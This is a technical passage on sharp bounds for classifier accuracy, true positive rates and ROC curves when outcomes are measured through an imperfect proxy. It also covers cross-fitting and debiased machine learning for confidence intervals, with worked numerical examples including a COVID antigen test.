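Precision is the simplest case because β1 is never negative. Its bounds are the bounds on the true rate among flagged cases, 0.60 to 0.80 in the running example. Mean square error requires more care, partly because a higher value is worse. Suppose the classifier gives flagged cases a score of 0.7 and the others a score of 0.1. The error is largest when the true rate is 0.60 among flagged cases and 0.15 among the others, and smallest when those rates are 0.80 and 0.05. The mean square error is between 0.074 and 0.154, compared with 0.114 when measured against the proxy.

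Anyone who programs these bounds from the paper should check the formula labeled as the upper bound on overall performance in the appendix on proxies. It uses the lower true rate regardless of the sign of β1, so it gives the upper bound only if β1 is never positive. For accuracy, β1 is positive for some cases and negative for others, so the formula gives neither bound. In the running example, using the lower rate for both groups gives 0.88.

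### When the average of sharp bounds is sharp

Jonzon, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Adding covariates to bounds*, prove that averaging valid bounds on causal effects over groups always gives valid bounds for the population. But the average of sharp bounds is sharp only if some single distribution, consistent with the data and all the assumptions, comes arbitrarily close to every group's bound at once.

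In one of their examples, the assumptions imply that a treatment has the same average effect in two groups. The data from one group allow an effect as low as −1, while the data from the other rule out anything below 0. If the groups are equally large, averaging these two limits gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the overall effect. But the overall effect can't be below 0, because the effect is the same in both groups and the second group's data rule out negative values.

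The agreement rates in the running example don't link the groups in this way. The proxy's errors can all be false alarms among flagged cases and all missed positives among unflagged cases, so an accuracy of 0.80 is possible. If the evaluator also learns, perhaps from a population survey, that exactly 2,000 of the 10,000 cases are truly positive, 0.80 is no longer possible, because it requires 1,200 positives in each group, which is 400 too many in total. The lowest accuracy consistent with the survey is 0.84, with 1,200 flagged positives and 800 unflagged ones. The highest is still 0.92, with 1,600 and 400. Averaging the group bounds would still give 0.80 to 0.92, which is valid but no longer sharp. To get the sharp range, the evaluator has to add the survey total as a constraint and solve for both groups together.

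### How covariates narrow the range

An evaluator who knows the agreement rate for different kinds of case can sometimes get a narrower range than one who knows only the overall rate. The reason is easiest to see from a version of the lemma that applies directly to accuracy. A prediction is correct if the classifier agrees with the proxy and the proxy is right, or if it disagrees and the proxy is wrong. This has the same structure as the four-cell table, with "agrees with the proxy" in place of "proxy positive". If a is the apparent accuracy in any set of cases, then

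|1 − γ − a| ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − |γ − a|

The formula can be checked against the medical example in which two tests agree in 90% of cases and the reference test is right in 90%. It gives an accuracy between 0.8 and 1, the same limits that Obradović found for sensitivity and specificity. In machine learning, *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) derives upper and lower bounds on a classifier's true error rate when its errors and the labeler's are not independent.

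Suppose a different classifier has 10,000 test cases, split equally between two strata (groups defined by a covariate). The strata might be two hospitals with different record-keeping.

| | Stratum A | Stratum B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent accuracy | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Agreement rate | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Cases where classifier and proxy disagree | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Proxy errors | 400 | 100 | 500 |
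| Range for accuracy | 0.90 to 0.94 | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.85 to 0.95 |

The average of the ranges for the two strata is 0.85 to 0.89, less than half as wide as the range from the pooled figures. It is narrower because most of the proxy's errors are in stratum A, where the classifier almost always agrees with the proxy. At most 100 of the 400 errors there can fall on disagreements, so the classifier must share at least 300 of them. The pooled figures alone, 1,000 disagreements and 500 proxy errors, are consistent with the classifier being right every time the proxy was wrong, which would put its accuracy at 0.95.

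This happens because the absolute value is a convex function, so the average of absolute values is at least as large as the absolute value of the average. The upper bound subtracts the absolute value of the gap between apparent accuracy and the agreement rate. That gap is 0.06 in stratum A and −0.16 in stratum B. If the evaluator pools the strata, the gaps partly cancel and average −0.05, so the evaluator subtracts only 0.05. If the evaluator keeps them separate, the amount subtracted is the average of 0.06 and 0.16, which is 0.11.

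If the gap has the same sign in every stratum, no gaps cancel in the overall average, so stratifying doesn't tighten the bound. At the lower end here, the quantity inside the absolute value, 1 − γ − a, is negative in both strata, and the lower bound is 0.85 with or without stratifying. Stratifying also tightens neither bound in the running example. Apparent accuracy is below the agreement rate in both groups (0.70 against 0.90 among flagged cases, 0.90 against 0.95 among the others), so the overall figures of 0.86 and 0.94 already give the range of 0.80 to 0.92. Jonzon and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the lower bound on a treatment effect is a plain sum of observed probabilities, so averaging it over a covariate returns the original bound.

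A useful covariate therefore separates cases where the classifier copies the proxy's errors from cases where it departs from a good proxy. The width of the range, the upper bound minus the lower, gives a quick way to look for such covariates. Within any stratum, the width is twice the smallest of γ, 1 − γ, a and 1 − a. When γ and a are both above one half, this is twice the proxy's error rate or twice the disagreement rate, whichever is smaller. The disagreement rate of 0.02 sets the width in stratum A, and the proxy's error rate of 0.02 sets it in stratum B. If a covariate only separates easy cases from hard ones, the proxy's error rate may be smaller than the disagreement rate in both strata, and then stratifying leaves the average width unchanged.

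The gain also requires a separate agreement rate for each stratum. Using the overall rate of 0.95 for both would give a range of 0.85 to 0.92, but the drop in the upper bound from 0.95 to 0.92 would come entirely from assuming that the proxy is equally reliable in the two strata, which is false in this example.

In large samples, extra covariates can't widen sharp bounds. *Predicting the Distribution of Treatment Effects* (2024) makes this point for a related problem but warns that adjusting badly for an uninformative covariate can add noise and widen the bounds. It suggests computing the bounds with and without the covariates and keeping the overlap. With the absolute-value formula, noise is more likely to make the range too narrow. Suppose apparent accuracy and the agreement rate are both 0.90 in every stratum, so that the true upper bound is 1. If the evaluator estimates each from a separate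 sample of 100 cases per stratum, the two estimates will differ by about 0.03 on average, and the estimated upper bound will be about 0.97. Adding more strata of the same size won't remove this error, and neither will keeping the overlap with the pooled range.

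## Deriving bounds on the true positive rate

To bound the true positive rate, the evaluator has to deal with an unknown denominator. The number of truly positive cases depends on the same unknown true rates as the number of positives that the classifier flagged:

true positive rate = E[hμ*] / E[μ*]

Let l(x) and u(x) be the lowest and highest true rates consistent with the proxy rate and the agreement rate, so μ*(x) lies between them.

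Dividing the smallest possible numerator by the largest possible denominator, and the largest numerator by the smallest denominator, gives bounds that are valid but too wide. In the running example, they are 0.12 / 0.28 = 0.43 and 0.16 / 0.16 = 1.00. The lower bound is too low because it uses a true rate of 0.60 for the flagged cases in the numerator and 0.80 in the denominator, although the same cases can have only one true rate.

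To avoid this, split the denominator into flagged and unflagged positives:

true positive rate = E[hμ*] / (E[hμ*] + E[(1 − h)μ*])

Now each group of cases has its own term. The ratio rises when there are more flagged positives and falls when there are more unflagged ones. It is therefore highest when flagged cases have their highest true rate and unflagged cases their lowest:

upper bound = E[hu] / (E[hu] + E[(1 − h)l])

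Swapping l and u gives the lower bound:

lower bound = E[hl] / (E[hl] + E[(1 − h)u])

In the running example, the true rate is between 0.60 and 0.80 among the 2,000 flagged cases and between 0.05 and 0.15 among the 8,000 others. The upper bound on the true positive rate is therefore 1,600 / (1,600 + 400) = 0.80, and the lower bound is 1,200 / (1,200 + 1,200) = 0.50. The bounds are this far apart even though the proxy is wrong in only 6% of cases.

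The same method bounds the false positive rate, with 1 − μ* in place of μ*. The false positive rate is lowest when flagged cases have their highest true rate and unflagged cases their lowest, which gives 400 / 8,000 = 0.05. The opposite case gives the maximum, 800 / 7,600 = 0.105.

Rambachan and colleagues prove that the true positive rate can take every value between its bounds. As with accuracy, the bounds are sharp only if the true rates in different groups can vary independently. If a survey establishes that there are 2,000 positives, the true positive rate is the number of flagged positives divided by 2,000, and its range narrows to between 0.60 and 0.80.

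True outcomes for some cases also narrow the range. With labels for 40% of the flagged cases, three quarters of them positive, the true rate among flagged cases was between 0.66 and 0.78. If the evaluator also has labels for 40% of the unflagged cases, and 10% of those labels are positive, the true rate among unflagged cases is between 0.07 and 0.13. The true positive rate is then between 0.56 and 0.74.

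### Why rare positives make the range wide

The proxy's 400 errors among unflagged cases are only 5% of that group, but they are half as many as the 800 cases the proxy marks positive there. The classifier could therefore have missed anywhere from 400 to 1,200 positives. The total number of positives could be anywhere from 1,600 to 2,800. The number of negatives varies proportionally much less, from 7,200 to 8,400, which is one reason the range for the false positive rate is narrower.

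The problem usually gets worse as positives become rarer. The table shows the effect, for 10,000 cases, of cutting the numbers of flagged cases and proxy positives by half or by nine tenths. In every column, the proxy still mislabels 10% of flagged cases and 400 unflagged ones, and the apparent true positive rate is 0.636.

| | Running example | Half as many | A tenth as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases | 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
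| Proxy positives among unflagged cases | 800 | 400 | 80 |
| True positives among flagged cases | 1,200 to 1,600 | 600 to 800 | 120 to 160 |
| True positives among unflagged cases | 400 to 1,200 | 0 to 800 | 320 to 480 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 to 0.92 | 0.88 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| True positive rate | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.43 to 1.00 | 0.20 to 0.33 |

In the middle column, accuracy looks better and has a narrower range, but the classifier may identify all of the positives or fewer than half of them.

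The last column has a narrow range for a different reason. The proxy makes 400 errors among the unflagged cases but marks only 80 of those cases positive, so at least 320 of the errors must be missed positives. The true positive rate is therefore at most 0.33, far below the apparent 0.636. This conclusion requires the error count to be exact. If the evaluator knows only that there are at most 400 such errors, there may be no missed positives, and the range is 0.20 to 1.00. For rare outcomes, an evaluator should check whether the agreement rate is exact or only a minimum before relying on a narrow range.

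### When the proxy errs in one direction

If we know the agreement rates and the direction of error, we can calculate the true positive rate exactly, as we can accuracy. The table compares the two one-directional cases with the two extremes.

| Proxy's errors | Flagged positives | Unflagged positives | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All count against the classifier | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0.50 | 0.105 | 0.80 |
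| All are missed positives | 1,600 | 1,200 | 0.571 | 0.056 | 0.84 |
| All are false positives | 1,200 | 400 | 0.75 | 0.095 | 0.88 |
| All count in the classifier's favor | 1,600 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.92 |

The true positive rate is below the apparent 0.636 if the proxy only misses positives, and above it if the proxy only adds false positives.

Knowing only the direction of the proxy's errors, and not the agreement rates, again leaves a wide range for the true positive rate. If the proxy can only miss positives, every proxy positive is real and any proxy negative might be positive, so the true positive rate is between 0.15 and 0.71. If the proxy can only add false positives, the rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1, because any of the 2,200 proxy positives might be false.

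An independence assumption can replace the agreement rates. Suppose the proxy's only errors are missed positives, and it is equally likely to miss a positive whether or not the classifier flagged it. The proxy positives are then a representative sample of all positives, so the apparent true positive rate equals the true one, however many positives the proxy misses. Fawkes and colleagues prove this for the false negative rate (one minus the true positive rate) within demographic groups, in an analysis of a classifier trained on the COMPAS data. Their appendix reverses the condition on the proxy's errors, printing it as P(Y = 1, Y_P = 0) = 0, where Y_P is the proxy, which describes a proxy that never misses a positive. Under the printed condition, independence makes the apparent and true false positive rates equal, but not the apparent and true false negative rates.

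The running example doesn't satisfy the independence assumption. If all the errors are missed positives, the proxy missed 200 of the 1,600 positives that the classifier flagged (12.5%) and 400 of the 1,200 that it didn't (33%). The proxy was more likely to catch positives that the classifier also caught, so the apparent true positive rate of 0.636 exceeds the actual rate of 0.571.

In a common version of the one-directional problem, a dataset contains some confirmed positives but no confirmed negatives. In a patient registry, for example, anyone without a diagnosis might be healthy or undiagnosed. Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2015) derive bounds for this setting in *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. They assume that the known positives are a random sample of all positives and that the evaluator knows β, the share of unlabelled cases that are positive.

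Claesen and colleagues start from the true positive rate. Suppose the classifier flags 70 of 100 known positives. The estimated true positive rate is 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.79. Suppose also that the classifier flags 2,000 of 10,000 unlabelled cases and that β is 0.20, so the unlabelled cases include 2,000 hidden positives. Under the random-sample assumption, the classifier flags between 61% and 79% of these, or 1,220 to 1,580. The rest of the 2,000 flagged cases, 420 to 780, are false positives. Dividing by the 8,000 hidden negatives gives a false positive rate between 0.053 and 0.098. They prove that these limits are the tightest possible given β and the interval for the true positive rate. The calculation does not require identifying which unlabelled cases are positive.

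This range comes mostly from sampling error, so more known positives would shrink it, but uncertainty about β would remain. If the true positive rate were exactly 0.70 but β could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, the false positive rate would be between 0.033 and 0.112, and precision among the unlabelled cases between 0.53 and 0.88. Some researchers avoid estimating β by counting every unlabelled case as negative. Here that would give a false positive rate of 0.20, more than double the upper end of the earlier range. Claesen and colleagues show that this practice can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong model.

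The random-sample assumption is the weak point, because doctors probably diagnose severe cases first and a classifier probably detects severe cases more easily. The known positives would then make the classifier look better than it is, just as the proxy does in the running example.

### Sensitivity and specificity together

An evaluator often wants to know both the true positive rate (sensitivity) and specificity. Reporting a separate range for each loses information, because some pairs of values inside the two ranges are impossible.

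*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* derives the sharp joint set, meaning all the pairs that the data and assumptions allow, for an evaluator who knows the proxy's sensitivity and specificity. These two numbers fix the share of cases that are truly positive, p. The classifier's flags are either true positives or false positives, so the share of cases it flags, q, must satisfy

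q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Because p and q are both known, each value of sensitivity determines the value of specificity. The joint set is a line segment along which sensitivity and specificity rise together.

If the proxy in the running example has an overall sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, then p is 0.20. The classifier's sensitivity is between 0.50 and 0.80, as before, and its specificity is between 0.875 and 0.95. The segment runs from (0.50, 0.875) to (0.80, 0.95). The pair (0.80, 0.875) lies within both ranges yet is impossible, because a classifier with those rates would flag 26% of cases, but this one flags 20%.

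Agreement rates for flagged and unflagged cases don't determine the number of positives, so under that assumption the joint set is a region instead of a line. The region's corners correspond to the four arrangements in the table of one-directional errors.

Obradović applies the joint set to BinaxNOW, the rapid COVID-19 test, using the authorization study and independent data from Shah and colleagues. He again assumes that RT-PCR detects 90% of infections and gives no false positives, and also that the two tests tend to wrongly agree for infected people. All the people with symptoms were tested within seven days of falling ill.

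| | Authorization study, symptoms | Independent study, symptoms | Independent study, no symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 460 | 929 | 877 |
| Positive on both tests | 99 | 199 | 33 |
| Positive on RT-PCR only | 18 | 44 | 15 |
| Positive on the antigen test only | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 0.846 | 0.819 | 0.688 |
| True sensitivity | 0.761 to 0.800 | 0.737 to 0.744 | 0.619 to 0.669 |
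| Apparent specificity | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| True specificity | 0.985 to 1.000 | 0.997 to 1.000 | 0.994 to 0.997 |

The first column shows where the line segment comes from. RT-PCR found 117 infections, which at 90% sensitivity implies 130 in total. The antigen test detected 99 of them for certain, but it's unknown whether the five people who were positive on the antigen test alone were infected. If none of them was, the test's sensitivity is 99 / 130 = 0.761, and five false positives among 330 healthy people give a specificity of 0.985. If all five were infected, its sensitivity is 104 / 130 = 0.800 and its specificity is 1. Each additional infection among the five raises both figures.

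The assumption about shared errors does not change this column, because it allows the antigen test to have detected as many as half of the 13 infections that RT-PCR missed, which is more than five. For people without symptoms, however, the assumption lowers the upper bound on sensitivity from 0.712 to 0.669.

The US Food and Drug Administration required a minimum estimated sensitivity of 80% for emergency authorization. The apparent sensitivity of 0.846 meets this requirement. The true sensitivity meets it only at the very top of its range in the authorization study, and falls short in both groups of the independent study. Obradović also rejects, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the apparent pair (0.846, 0.985) is the true one. These results depend on the assumed 90% sensitivity of RT-PCR. A lower value would mean that both tests may have missed more infections, and he finds that it widens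 the gap between the apparent and true false negative rates.

The shape of the joint set matters when someone uses the two rates to calculate something else. Suppose the classifier in the running example flags 30% of cases in a new population, with the same sensitivity and specificity as before. Applying the inversion formula at the two ends of the segment puts the prevalence of the true outcome between 0.33 and 0.47. Treating the ranges for sensitivity and specificity as unrelated would give 0.26 to 0.56, which is more than twice as wide. If the classifier flagged 20% of the new population, as it did in the original one, both ends of the segment would give exactly 0.20, so the evaluator would know the prevalence even though the classifier's sensitivity and specificity were still uncertain.

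### Measures that use the score

Some measures of positive-class performance use the score instead of the yes/no prediction. One is the average score among truly positive cases, which Rambachan and colleagues call the generalized true positive rate. In general, the evaluator chooses a weight β0(x) for each kind of case and wants its average among the true positives:

E[β0(X) | Y* = 1] = E[β0μ*] / E[μ*]

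This quantity is the ordinary true positive rate when β0 = h and the average score when β0 = s. Finding its largest and smallest values requires optimizing a ratio of two linear expressions under linear constraints, which is called a linear-fractional program.

The closed form no longer applies directly, because a positive case with a middling score could raise or lower the average. It raises the average only if its score β0(x) is above the average. To get the largest average, the evaluator uses the highest true rate u(x) where β0(x) exceeds a cut-off λ and the lowest true rate l(x) elsewhere, with λ equal to the largest average itself. To get the smallest average, the evaluator does the reverse, with λ equal to the smallest average.

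A direct argument shows that this works, although it sounds circular. The average is at least λ exactly when E[(β0 − λ)μ*] is zero or more. For a given λ, that expression is largest when μ* equals u where β0 > λ and l where β0 < λ. This maximum falls as λ increases, and the upper bound is the λ at which it reaches zero. Rambachan and colleagues derive the same rule from the dual of a linear program, a companion problem with the same optimal value.

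For an example, divide the 8,000 unflagged cases in two, so that there are three scores:

| Score | Cases | Proxy positives | Proxy errors | True positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (flagged) | 2,000 | 1,400 | 200 | 1,200 to 1,600 |
| 0.55 | 2,000 | 500 | 200 | 300 to 700 |
| 0.10 | 6,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 to 500 |

The evaluator can find the upper bound by moving groups to their highest true rate one at a time, starting from the highest score. With every group at its lowest rate, the average score among true positives is 0.634. Moving the 0.70 group up raises the average to 0.648. Moving the 0.55 group up as well lowers it to 0.631, because 0.55 is below the average, so the upper bound is 0.648. To find the lower bound, the evaluator returns every group to its lowest rate and starts from the lowest score instead. Moving the 0.10 group up gives 0.528, and moving the 0.55 group up as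 well raises that to 0.531, so the lower bound is 0.528. The 0.55 group stays at its lowest true rate for both bounds because its score is below 0.648 and above 0.528.

With a yes/no classifier, the weights are only 0 and 1. Any cut-off between them therefore separates flagged cases from unflagged ones, and the rule reduces to the closed form.

Software can also solve the problem as an ordinary linear program, using a substitution that Charnes and Cooper published in 1962. Write the true rate as μ* = l + (u − l)U, where U(x) is between 0 and 1 and measures how far the true rate is from its lower limit. The ratio becomes

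(E[β0l] + E[β0(u − l)U]) / (E[l] + E[(u − l)U])

Now let V be one divided by the denominator, and let W = UV. The evaluator maximizes

E[β0l]V + E[β0(u − l)W]

subject to 0 ≤ W ≤ V and E[l]V + E[(u − l)W] = 1. Everything is linear in V and W, and dividing W by V recovers U. At the upper bound in the example, 2,000 of the 10,000 cases are positive, so the denominator is 0.2 and V is 5. W is 5 for the 0.70 group and 0 for the others. The objective is 0.1015 × 5 + 0.028 × 5 = 0.6475, the same 0.648 as before.

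Sorting by score is simpler when the only constraints are the bounds l and u. The linear program is useful when the evaluator also knows something that links the groups, such as the total number of positives from a survey. The cut-off rule may then fail, but the linear program still works because the extra constraint stays linear after the substitution.

### ROC curves

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold for flagging a case. An evaluator can apply the closed form at each threshold and draw one curve through the most favorable points and another through the least favorable ones. At any one threshold, the most favorable point is attainable because the same arrangement of proxy errors maximizes the true positive rate and minimizes the false positive rate.

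The upper-bound curve may not be attainable at every threshold at once. In the three-score example, a threshold of 0.6 flags only the top group. The true positive rate can then be as high as 0.80, but only if the 0.55 group has 300 positives, the fewest possible. A threshold of 0.5 also flags the 0.55 group. The rate can then be as high as 2,300 / 2,400 = 0.958, but only if that group has 700 positives, the most possible. If it does have 700, the true positive rate at the 0.6 threshold is at most 1,600 / 2,400 = 0.667.

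The true ROC curve still lies between the two curves drawn this way, so they are valid bounds at every threshold. But a summary of the upper curve, such as the area under it, can be better than that of any classifier consistent with the data. Here the area is 0.933, while the largest area that a single arrangement of the proxy's errors can produce is 0.925. To get sharp bounds on the area, the evaluator has to optimize the area itself, taking all the thresholds together.

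The same issue arises with positive and unlabelled data. Claesen and colleagues bound ROC and precision-recall curves by constructing a table of true and false positives at each possible cut-off in the ranking. They use confidence limits on the share of positives above each cut-off, and note that there may be no set of positives in the ranking that matches those limits at every cut-off.

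## Cross-fitting and confidence intervals

When the evaluator estimates the agreement rate γ(x) from a labelled subset, errors in the estimate carry over into the bounds. The agreement rate and the chance of a label, π1(x), are nuisance functions, which means that the evaluator has to estimate them but isn't interested in them for their own sake. A plug-in estimator inserts the fitted functions into the formula for a bound and averages over the cases, with no allowance for their errors.

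A corrected score limits the effect of those errors. It is a formula computed for each case (not to be confused with the classifier's score s(X)), and its average over the cases estimates the bound. It adds a term to the plug-in formula that compares the fitted agreement rate with how often the proxy was right among labelled cases. If the fitted rate is too high, the labelled cases contain more proxy errors than it predicts, and the term adds the missing errors back. The term weights each labelled case's prediction error by π0(x)/π1(x), where π0(x) = 1 − π1(x). This ratio is the number of similar unlabelled cases that the labelled case represents.

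The evaluator also has to decide which cases to fit the nuisance functions on and how to construct a confidence interval from the estimated bounds. Cross-fitting settles the first question by fitting the functions on one part of the data, computing the scores on the rest, and rotating the parts.

In the running example, the proxy's error rate is lower than both its positive rate and its negative rate in each group. Where that holds, the true rate can differ from the proxy rate by at most the error rate, so the scores for the two bounds on accuracy are b − e and b + e. For a labelled case, b is 1 if the prediction matches the true outcome. For an unlabelled case, b is 1 if the prediction matches the proxy. The other term is

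e = (1 − D)(1 − γ(X)) + D × (π0(X) / π1(X)) × (M − (1 − γ(X)))

where M is 1 if a labelled case's proxy is wrong and 0 if it is right. The first part of e is the plug-in formula, which applies to unlabelled cases, and the second is the correction, which comes from labelled ones. The average of e estimates the proxy's errors among unlabelled cases, as a share of all cases.

### The procedure

1. Split the cases at random into K folds of about equal size.
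2. For each fold, fit γ and π1 on the cases outside it. To fit γ, use the labelled cases to predict from the covariates whether the proxy is right. To fit π1, use all the cases to predict which ones have labels.
3. Insert the fitted functions into the formula for e and compute both scores for every case inside the fold.
4. Average each score over all n cases. The averages are the estimated lower and upper bounds.
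5. Compute the variance of each score and the covariance between them, and divide all three by n. The results form a two-by-two matrix, and the square roots of its two variances are the standard errors of the bounds.

Rambachan and colleagues also fit the true rate among labelled cases and the proxy rate among unlabelled ones. These two extra functions cancel out of the scores for these bounds, because the data already contain the true outcomes and proxies they predict. The classifier has to be fixed before the analysis starts. If its developers trained it on the evaluation cases, cross-fitting the nuisance functions won't remove the resulting optimistic bias.

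As an example of the matrix, suppose that the true outcome is unobserved for all 10,000 cases in the running example and that the evaluator wants the accuracy among cases like these. The agreement rates come from 1,100 other cases that someone chose to label, 220 of them flagged and 880 not. The estimated bounds are then the apparent accuracy minus and plus the proxy's estimated error rate. The standard error is 0.0035 for the apparent accuracy and 0.0071 for the error rate, so each bound has a standard error of about 0.008. The bounds have a correlation of about −0.6, because overestimating the proxy's error rate lowers the lower bound and raises the upper one. The labelled cases account for about four fifths of each bound's variance, so ten times as many unlabelled cases would reduce the standard errors only to about 0.007.

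### What cross-fitting prevents

The gap between an estimated bound and the true bound is the sum of a sampling term, an overfitting term and a product bias.

The sampling term is the sampling error that would remain even if the evaluator knew γ and π1 exactly. It is approximately normal, so a standard error describes it well.

The overfitting term arises because the fitted functions contain noise, which is related to the scored cases if the evaluator used those same cases for fitting. Suppose the evaluator fits γ on all the data with a decision tree grown until it reproduces every labelled case. Then M − (1 − γ) is zero for every labelled case, and the correction disappears however badly the tree predicts new cases. Velez (2024), in *Debiased Machine Learning with Many Cross-Fitting Folds*, calls the effect of fitting and scoring on the same cases "own-observation bias".

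Cross-fitting breaks this link by scoring each fold's cases with functions fitted on the other folds. Within a fold, the overfitting term is then the difference between the average of independent errors and their expected value. Its size is roughly the typical error in the scores divided by the square root of n. With 10,000 cases and scores that are typically off by 0.1, that is 0.001. The term becomes negligible as long as the fitted functions approach the true ones with more data, however slowly.

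The product bias is what the correction leaves behind. Writing γ̂ and π̂1 for the fitted functions, the bias in e among cases with covariates x is

(γ̂ − γ)(π1 − π̂1) / π̂1

If the fitted agreement rate is 0.95 instead of 0.90, and the fitted chance of a label is 0.45 instead of 0.50, the bias is 0.05 × 0.05 / 0.45, or about 0.006. Without the correction it would be 0.025 in absolute value. Cross-fitting doesn't affect this bias, which depends only on how well the evaluator estimates the two functions.

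Debiased machine learning combines corrected scores with cross-fitting, and both are necessary. In the simulations in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025), cross-fitting brought little benefit when the scores were uncorrected, and corrected scores without cross-fitting often gave unreliable inference. Using both was the most robust approach.

### Conditions for root-n inference

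Root-n inference means confidence intervals from an estimator whose error is approximately normal and shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size n. Rambachan and colleagues prove that the two estimated bounds are jointly normal in large samples under three main conditions. For the scores above, they amount to the following:

- Overlap: the true and fitted chances of a label both stay above some positive minimum for every kind of case.
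- Consistency: the errors in γ̂ and π̂1 shrink to zero as the sample grows.
- A small product: the typical error in γ̂ times the typical error in π̂1 shrinks faster than one over the square root of n.

The product condition holds if both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), because their product then shrinks faster than n^(−1/2). With 10,000 cases, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and n^(−1/2) is 0.01. The evaluator can therefore use flexible machine learning methods, whose errors usually shrink more slowly than n^(−1/2). An accurate estimate of one function can also offset a poor estimate of the other. If the evaluator chose the cases to label at random with known probabilities, π1 has no error, and even a poor fit for γ causes no bias.

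The learners' errors are not guaranteed to shrink faster than n to the power −1/4. If we know only that a function of d covariates has q derivatives, the best achievable rate is n to the power −q/(2q + d), which is faster than n to the power −1/4 only if q is more than half of d. With 20 covariates, that requires more than ten derivatives. Learners can do better if only a few covariates matter or the function has a simple form, but we can't establish from a single dataset that the errors are shrinking fast enough. If they aren't, the estimated bounds may still approach the true ones, but the confidence intervals will be centred in the wrong place and contain the true bounds less often than they should.

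### How many folds, and how many splits

More folds leave more data for fitting each nuisance function: half with two folds, 80% with five and 90% with ten. In the example with 1,100 labels, that leaves about 550, 880 or 990 labelled cases for learning γ. *DoubleML* (2021), which describes an R package for these methods, reports that four or five folds worked better than two in various applications and simulations. *ddml* (2023), which describes a similar package for Stata, recommends five as a baseline and finds that more folds help especially in small samples. In one example in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016), five folds gave lower standard errors than two with every learner, but the paper found no general relationship between the number of folds and the standard errors.

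Velez shows that any number of folds from two to n gives valid inference if the learner is stable, meaning that replacing one case barely changes its predictions. For a narrower class of learners, including some local regressions, more folds also reduce bias and mean squared error, with diminishing gains. For that class, he recommends using as many folds as computing time allows.

Some evaluators compute a separate estimate in each fold and average the results. When the folds are the same size, this gives the same accuracy estimate as pooling all the cases. The two methods can give different estimates of a ratio such as precision, and pooling the cases before dividing is safer. In Velez's simulation of a treatment effect defined as a ratio, averaging over 30 folds produced 95% intervals that contained the true value less than 87% of the time, while pooling kept the coverage at 95%.

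Cases from the same patient or branch office should go into the same fold, as *ddml* advises. Otherwise the evaluator scores cases with functions fitted on their near-duplicates.

The random split adds noise, so rerunning the procedure on the same data can give slightly different bounds. Evaluators usually repeat the whole procedure with new splits and report the median of each bound. *Machine learning for causal inference* (2020) used 100 splits and preferred the median because outliers affect the mean more. To get a standard error, the evaluator adds the squared distance between each split's estimate and the median estimate to that split's variance, then takes the square root of the median of these sums.

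*Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) measured this noise on medical data from 5,735 patients. It was largest with double cross-fitting, a variant that fits the two nuisance functions on separate parts of the data. With this variant, estimates from single splits varied by 0.003 to 0.004, and medians over eight repetitions were still up to 0.004 below where they settled after 100. The paper recommends fixing the number of repetitions in advance, which also stops an evaluator from running new splits until a favourable result appears.

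### When splitting is unnecessary

In the running example, the nuisance functions are proportions among flagged and unflagged cases. Functions this simple can't overfit much, so the evaluator can fit and score on the same cases. Older theory covers this approach when the fitted functions belong to a sufficiently simple family, known as a Donsker class. A logistic regression with a small, fixed number of terms qualifies, but many machine learning methods do not.

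In *Debiased Machine Learning without Sample-Splitting for Stable Estimators*, Chen, Syrgkanis and Austern (2022) replace this restriction with a requirement that changing one training case changes the learner's scores by an amount that shrinks faster than 1/√n. They prove that bagging, which averages many models trained on random subsamples, can meet this requirement if the subsamples are drawn without replacement and their size grows more slowly than √n.

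The evaluator can then use every case for fitting, which helps in moderate samples. But with 10,000 cases the square root of n is only 100, and models trained on 100 cases may miss real variation in the agreement rate. Chen and colleagues also require the nuisance errors to shrink faster than n to the power −1/4, so stability alone isn't enough. Cross-fitting is the safer default unless labels are very scarce.

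### Intervals for the true value and for the whole range

A 95% confidence interval for the identified set must contain the whole range between the true lower and upper bounds in at least 95% of samples. This is stricter than the requirement for a 95% interval for the true accuracy, which only has to contain that one number equally often.

Suppose the estimated bounds are 0.80 and 0.92, each with a standard error of 0.008. To cover the whole range between the true bounds with 95% confidence, the evaluator extends both ends by 1.96 standard errors and gets 0.784 to 0.936. Each end falls short in 2.5% of samples, so the interval misses part of the range in no more than 5%. To cover only the true accuracy, 1.645 standard errors are enough, which gives 0.787 to 0.933. The smaller extension works because the true accuracy can't be close to both bounds. If it equals the true lower bound, the interval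 can realistically miss it only by starting too high, which happens in 5% of samples.

The interval for the true accuracy is suited to claims about how good this classifier is, and the interval for the set to claims about the full range of accuracies that the data and assumptions allow. The evaluator should also report the estimated bounds, because they show where the uncertainty comes from. The interval from 0.787 to 0.933 is 0.146 wide, and 0.12 of that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) similarly estimates the range of possible racial disparities in lending when the lender has no record of applicants' race, and uses debiased machine learning to put confidence intervals around that range.

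### When the range is nearly a point

The multiplier of 1.645 is too small when the two bounds almost coincide, which happens if the proxy is almost perfect or nearly every case has a label. The interval can then miss the true value on either side, and its coverage can fall to 90%.

Imbens and Manski proposed a solution in 2004, which *On the power properties of inference for parameters with interval identified sets* (2024) compares with later alternatives. Let w be the estimated width of the range divided by the larger of the two standard errors, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The multiplier c solves

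Φ(c + w) − Φ(−c) = 0.95

| Width of the range in standard errors (w) | Multiplier (c) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.77 |
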